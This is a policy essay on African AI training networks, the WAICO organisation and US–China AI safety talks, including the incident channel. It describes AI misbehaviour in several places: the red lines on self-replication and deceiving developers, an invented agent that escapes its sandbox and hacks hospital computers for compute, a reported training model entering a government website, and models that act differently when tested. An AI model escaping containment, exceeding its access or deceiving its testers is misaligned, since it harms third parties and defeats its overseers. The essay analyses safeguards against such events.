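In 2017, a group of African researchers started the Deep Learning Indaba without waiting for governments to act. It is a yearly meeting named after a Zulu word for a gathering to discuss important matters. One of the founders, Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind, had found that almost no authors at the 2016 NeurIPS conference worked in Africa. About 300 people came to the first Indaba, in Johannesburg, for a week of lectures and programming exercises. The meeting has since moved around the continent, and volunteers hold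 smaller versions in dozens of countries.

Masakhane, an online group that builds language technology for African languages, grew out of this community in 2019. Its name means roughly "we build together" in Zulu. At first it worked on translation, with a method that needed little money. A volunteer who spoke Yoruba, for example, would collect sentences that existed in both Yoruba and English. For many languages, the largest collection came from the magazines of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The volunteer then used a ready-made program on free online computing to train a small translation model and score it on sentences left out of the training data. Masakhane published the data, the program and the score so that others could try to improve on the result.

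*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, a 2020 paper by Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors, reports the group's baseline translation results for more than 30 languages. People checked the translations for about a third of these languages. Many contributors had no formal training in the field.

Later work produced findings that researchers elsewhere could use. In 2022, a team led by David Adelani published a dataset in 20 African languages for training software to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. When a language has no such data, developers usually train a model on English and hope that the skill carries over. The dataset covered enough languages for the team to test alternatives to English, and starting from the most suitable one raised the accuracy score by an average of 14 points.

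These results are good evidence that the method produces research cheaply, but weaker evidence about its effect on careers. People who join a volunteer research group are already unusually motivated, and some of Masakhane's leading members had university posts in Europe or North America. The Indaba's organisers could measure how much it changes someone's prospects by comparing people they accepted with similar applicants they had to turn away.

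### Do the people who are trained leave?

Training makes a researcher more valuable to employers everywhere, and those in California or London can usually pay the most. It also brings references, publications and foreign contacts, which help with a visa or doctoral application. The pull of work and study abroad is strong in India. According to an earlier edition of Ma and Yang's talent study, only about a fifth of top AI researchers with an Indian first degree were working in India in 2022.

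Emigration can leave a country with more skilled people, because the chance of going abroad can persuade many others to study. The economists Abarcar and Theoharides examined what happened in the Philippines when the United States admitted more foreign nurses. For every nurse who left, about nine more people qualified as nurses. The response would probably be smaller and slower in AI departments that lack supervisors, because they could not expand as quickly as the Philippines' private nursing schools.

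In a study of India's software industry, Khanna and Morales found that the prospect of an American H-1B visa drew students into computer science. Many either never got a visa or came home when it expired, and they helped the industry grow. India already had software companies that could hire them. A machine learning graduate who returns to a country without such companies may have to found one or change careers.

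Emigrants can also contribute from abroad. Adelani, who is from Nigeria, earned a doctorate in Germany and became a professor in Montreal, and he still leads work on African languages with colleagues in Africa. Work on language data suits remote collaboration because the speakers live in the emigrants' home countries and the work needs few chips. Frontier model research is harder to do this way because companies and governments restrict who can use those models and from where.

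Nobody seems to have tracked a large group of African AI trainees long enough to say how many leave, return or work remotely. Fewer trainees may emigrate permanently after Chinese training than after American training, because China's leading laboratories employ few foreigners. This would benefit the trainees' home countries if graduates returned, but they could also use a Chinese degree to get a job in a third country.

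### Filling a gap or building a bloc

Supporters of WAICO say it fills a gap that richer countries left. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, points to the United States' retreat from international work on AI rules and its cuts to funding for cyber diplomacy. The United States added to the gap in June 2025, when it fully or partly barred citizens of eight of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, including Sudan, Togo and Laos, from entering. Students from these countries who get a Chinese offer may not have an American alternative.

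Others see WAICO as the beginnings of a bloc. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, treats it as one part of a strategy that also includes spreading Chinese open-weight models and building cooperation networks. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise argues that cheap, capable models support China's attempt to set the rules. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) finds that Beijing used to concentrate on infrastructure and technical standards but now wants to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance.

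A bloc could form without pressure from Beijing. If WAICO trains a country's engineers on Chinese models and cloud services, the engineers will recommend what they know when their ministry buys an AI system. Other departments will then want compatible products, and changing supplier will become more expensive every year. The American export packages could have the same effect in favour of American companies.

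Standards could strengthen the effect. WAICO is open to every state, so if its members adopted Chinese technical rules and other governments accepted them as international standards, foreign companies might have to follow them to sell in those markets. WAICO has not adopted any standards so far, and each member has one vote, so the others could reject China's rules. SESEC considers it an open question whether the other members will shape WAICO's standards or simply adopt China's.

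Such a bloc could also close itself off only to a limited extent. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that governments can restrict hardware supplies but that software spreads too easily for a complete split. A country that has downloaded an open-weight Chinese model can keep running it, modify it or replace it without asking China. Governments are also used to dealing with several powers at once. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, studied 1,041 policy documents from international bodies and describes how ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its governance initiative and with Delhi on practical skills, without adopting any of their approaches. At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have nevertheless joined WAICO.

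The claim that WAICO fills a gap currently has more evidence, because the shortages are measurable and WAICO has not yet done anything that would tie its members to China. But both accounts could be true, since a country with no other offer has little power to negotiate WAICO's terms. Rich countries that fear a Chinese bloc would probably achieve more by funding laboratories and scholarships than by writing to governments to tell them to choose sides. Members could protect themselves by asking WAICO to teach with models from several countries and to publish who funds each programme.

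### Whether any of this work concerns AI safety

The treaty includes AI safety among WAICO's purposes. Magliveras lists a commitment to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". But SESEC describes WAICO's three work priorities as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN, without mentioning model testing or research on keeping AI under human control. The other training offers are also mainly about using AI, and a poor country with few researchers may reasonably put agriculture and health care first.

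Some of the same skills are useful for safety, however. For example, the automated judges that the network of AI safety institutes used were weak in Kiswahili. Correcting them takes people who know both the language and the technology, and Masakhane brings such people together. Its datasets do not test for dangerous behaviour, but its members could use the same method to write and check tests that do.

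WAICO could fund this work without anyone having to share secrets. Kenya helped write the network's Kiswahili tasks, and Tanzania, where most people speak the language, is also a WAICO member. Researchers in the two countries could test Chinese open-weight models for fraud, privacy leaks and weak safeguards, and publish the results. Chinese developers would learn where their models fail in a language that few of their staff speak. The work would also show whether an organisation that China hosts will publish unfavourable findings about Chinese products.

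## Talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments

The United States has not joined WAICO, so it deals with China on AI mainly through direct talks. Those talks began in May 2024, lapsed, and resumed in September 2026. Scientists from the two countries started meeting before the first round and kept meeting while the government talks were on hold.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

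The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior AI scientists and governance specialists, mainly from China, North America and Europe. They are a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks without government negotiators. The group first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton.

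Each of these meetings produced a short public statement. At Ditchley the scientists asked AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. In Beijing they listed "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceiving its developers about any of these. In Venice they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.

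It is hard to trace any effect of the dialogues on governments. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 resembles the Venice proposal, but officials could just as easily have copied the Cold War hotline. Any influence probably comes through individuals. Xue Lan, for example, has taken part in the dialogues and chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

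Brookings and Tsinghua University have held a smaller, unofficial dialogue on AI in national security for seven years. Edelman, a participant, told Brookings (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other, and that their wider political relationship repeatedly hinders it. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that such meetings maintain communication and build expert agreement that official talks can later use.

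### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings blames a mismatch between the delegations. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a group of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

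Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as one part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. China's science and industry ministries had only a supporting role.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the 2026 talks, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Agreement was relatively easy because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The understanding still allows AI to help detect an attack or recommend a response, so a president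 could formally be in control while having only a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation.

The Geneva channel and the State Department post that helped run it both ended after the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

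### Three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In a television interview during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also thought that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

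The first exchange took place on 20 September, during trade talks in New York between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Almost nothing is known about its content. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to it, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds only that it was the first such dialogue within the trade consultations. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China, had expected little more than agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

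Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Both governments then announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's text does not use it. The difference could matter because "superintelligence" in its usual sense would not cover an accident with one of today's AI agents, though the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general.

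The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military AI.

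| Subject | What the governments published | What Bessent said |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control over the decision to use them (both governments, 2024) | – |
| Regular dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits (both, September 2026) | It should include ways to test models before release |
| Incidents | A communication channel (both, September 2026) | Either side can alert the other to a serious incident |
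| Human control of AI | Xi's statement that the countries should ensure it (China, November 2026) | The leaders agreed on it for military decisions |

Bessent also said first that the military agreement covered "any military decisions" and then that it covered only major operations. The second version would let an AI system choose a single target by itself. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

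The governments had promised to hold another round of the dialogue in November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report on Bessent's interview mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the incident channel could work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in a closed computing environment. The agent finds a flaw in it, gets onto the internet and looks for more computing power to finish its task. It breaks into the computers of a hospital group in Shanghai, and the hospitals' appointment system stops working.

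| Step | In the invented example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | The company notices the agent's traffic and tells the US government | Whether companies must report, and how fast |
| 2. Decision | American officials conclude that the agent has reached systems in China | Which incidents are serious enough for an alert |
| 3. Alert | Washington sends Beijing the time of the escape and the internet addresses the agent is using | Who staffs the channel, and what an alert contains |
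| 4. Checking | Chinese specialists compare the alert with the hospitals' records and block those addresses | How the receiving side can check a claim |
| 5. Containment | The company shuts down the agent, and both sides search for copies | What each government must do after an alert |
| 6. Follow-up | The United States sends a short report on the cause | Whether anyone owes the other side an explanation |

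EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements had not specified the staffing, the threshold for an alert, or what should happen after one.

The alert matters most in the first few hours. Without it, Chinese investigators would see an attack on a hospital coming from American computers and might reasonably conclude that the US government was behind it. The Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending an alert and no common understanding of how to respond to one.

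A government that had ordered the attack could also send an alert falsely blaming a runaway agent. The sender could offer evidence for its account, but a full record of the agent's actions might reveal what the model can do and how weak the company's security is. Sharing times and internet addresses is a reasonable compromise, because the hospitals can check them against their own records without learning how the model works. They would show that the sender knew about the attack, but not that it was an accident.

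Nuclear safety offers a precedent for notifying other countries of AI incidents. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Later that year governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and lists the facts to report. The United States and China both belong to it. An AI convention could copy the list, but the threshold for reporting would be harder to write. In June 2026 an OpenAI model that was in training entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Officials might disagree about whether that was a serious incident or a minor intrusion.

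A channel also works only if somebody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline test it every hour. Washington and Beijing could do the same and also rehearse their response to an invented incident once or twice a year, which would quickly expose the gaps in the table.

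### What limits the talks

Chip export controls are the most persistent dispute. Bessent said in November that the most advanced AI chip China could buy was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, and only under licence. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to test the relationship.

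The American government sees its lead in AI as a matter of national security. Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, and said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). China considers the controls an attempt to hold back its development. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, says the controls harm companies in both countries and create artificial barriers to cooperation.

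If China asks for better chips in return for cooperation on safety, the talks will probably stall. But the chip controls may be becoming less useful as a bargaining tool. Bessent acknowledged that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought Chinese chips were many years behind. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models scored about 3 percent below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmarks can miss large differences in difficult work, so the real gap is probably wider. If the gap is closing at all, Bessent's explanation of why Beijing agreed to talk will become less convincing.

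American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation. The copier sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the original model's weights. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing it through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation on this scale breaks the companies' terms of use, but it is less clear which laws it breaks, because the copier takes only answers.

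The dispute makes joint safety work harder. A foreign team testing an American model has to send it thousands of questions and keep the answers, as a team copying the model would, so the company cannot easily tell from the traffic which one is happening. Registering testers and agreeing on limits to their questions would reduce the problem, but the company would still have to trust them.

Agreements on military AI would also be hard to verify. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but nobody can inspect a command centre in wartime to see whether an officer considered a computer's advice. An army could also comply on paper by having someone approve hundreds of targets in an hour. Bessent and He also do not command the armed forces. The governments are working on military crisis communications separately, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

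Bessent and He, the trade officials who handled the September exchange, have direct access to their leaders and meet often. The New York talks were the eighth round of their trade consultations. The two men also have similar jobs, which avoids the mismatch in Geneva. But neither is an AI specialist, and they discuss AI alongside tariffs and farm exports. A quarrel over tariffs could delay a technical meeting about model testing, and either side could offer a concession on safety in exchange for one on trade. Specialists from both countries could keep technical work going during such a quarrel by meeting between the leaders' summits.

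### Whether the talks include joint research

Neither government has announced any joint research under the dialogue. Bessent said on 10 November that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects. Even if China agrees to discuss them, each side would still do its own testing, so the exchange would be coordination rather than joint research.

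American experts mostly recommend starting small. At a Brookings event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on two harder problems: how to measure the risk that humans lose control of a model, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build closed test environments that reliably contain a model. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred to discuss standards and guidelines.

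The Chinese commentator Zhang Yue wants to go further in some fields. Zhang's article in Yicai Global, *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), proposes joint research on extreme weather, energy storage, clean energy, mathematics and astronomy, and would exclude military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also recommends that the two countries recognise each other's standards for safety testing and for labelling AI-generated content. The research topics avoid most of the security problems, but they apply AI to other sciences and would do little to make AI safer. Other Chinese specialists have proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises based on hypothetical accidents.

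Of these proposals, Sheehan's questions about test environments are the most promising for research. Companies in both countries need environments that agents can't escape, and improving these environments does not make a model more capable. Each side could build one, run the same open-weight agent inside it and exchange reports on how the agent escaped. The reports would have to leave out the flaws the agent used until somebody had fixed them, since hackers could use them too. The 1979 science agreement is an uncertain basis for such a project, because the version the governments renewed in 2024 covers only basic research.

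An official project would also give Chinese scientists political cover. Chan says that "it matters to have that kind of green light from the top in China". Official approval also matters in the United States, where a Chinese partner makes a project less popular.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring more countries into this discussion. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

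The part about human control should be the easiest to agree on, since Xi and Bessent have both publicly endorsed the idea. Independent checks will be harder. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Since the G20 works by consensus, Washington could therefore insist on weaker wording. China may also object if the checks mean foreign inspectors.

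The compact could add most to the American and Chinese talks on the disclosure of incidents. An escaped agent can attack computers in any country, but the incident channel would alert only two governments. Australia, whose health website OpenAI's model entered, belongs to the G20 but not to the channel. Under a shared rule, the country where an agent escaped would also have to warn other G20 members whose systems it had reached. The G20 would still have to decide how to warn countries outside the group, such as Kenya and Singapore.
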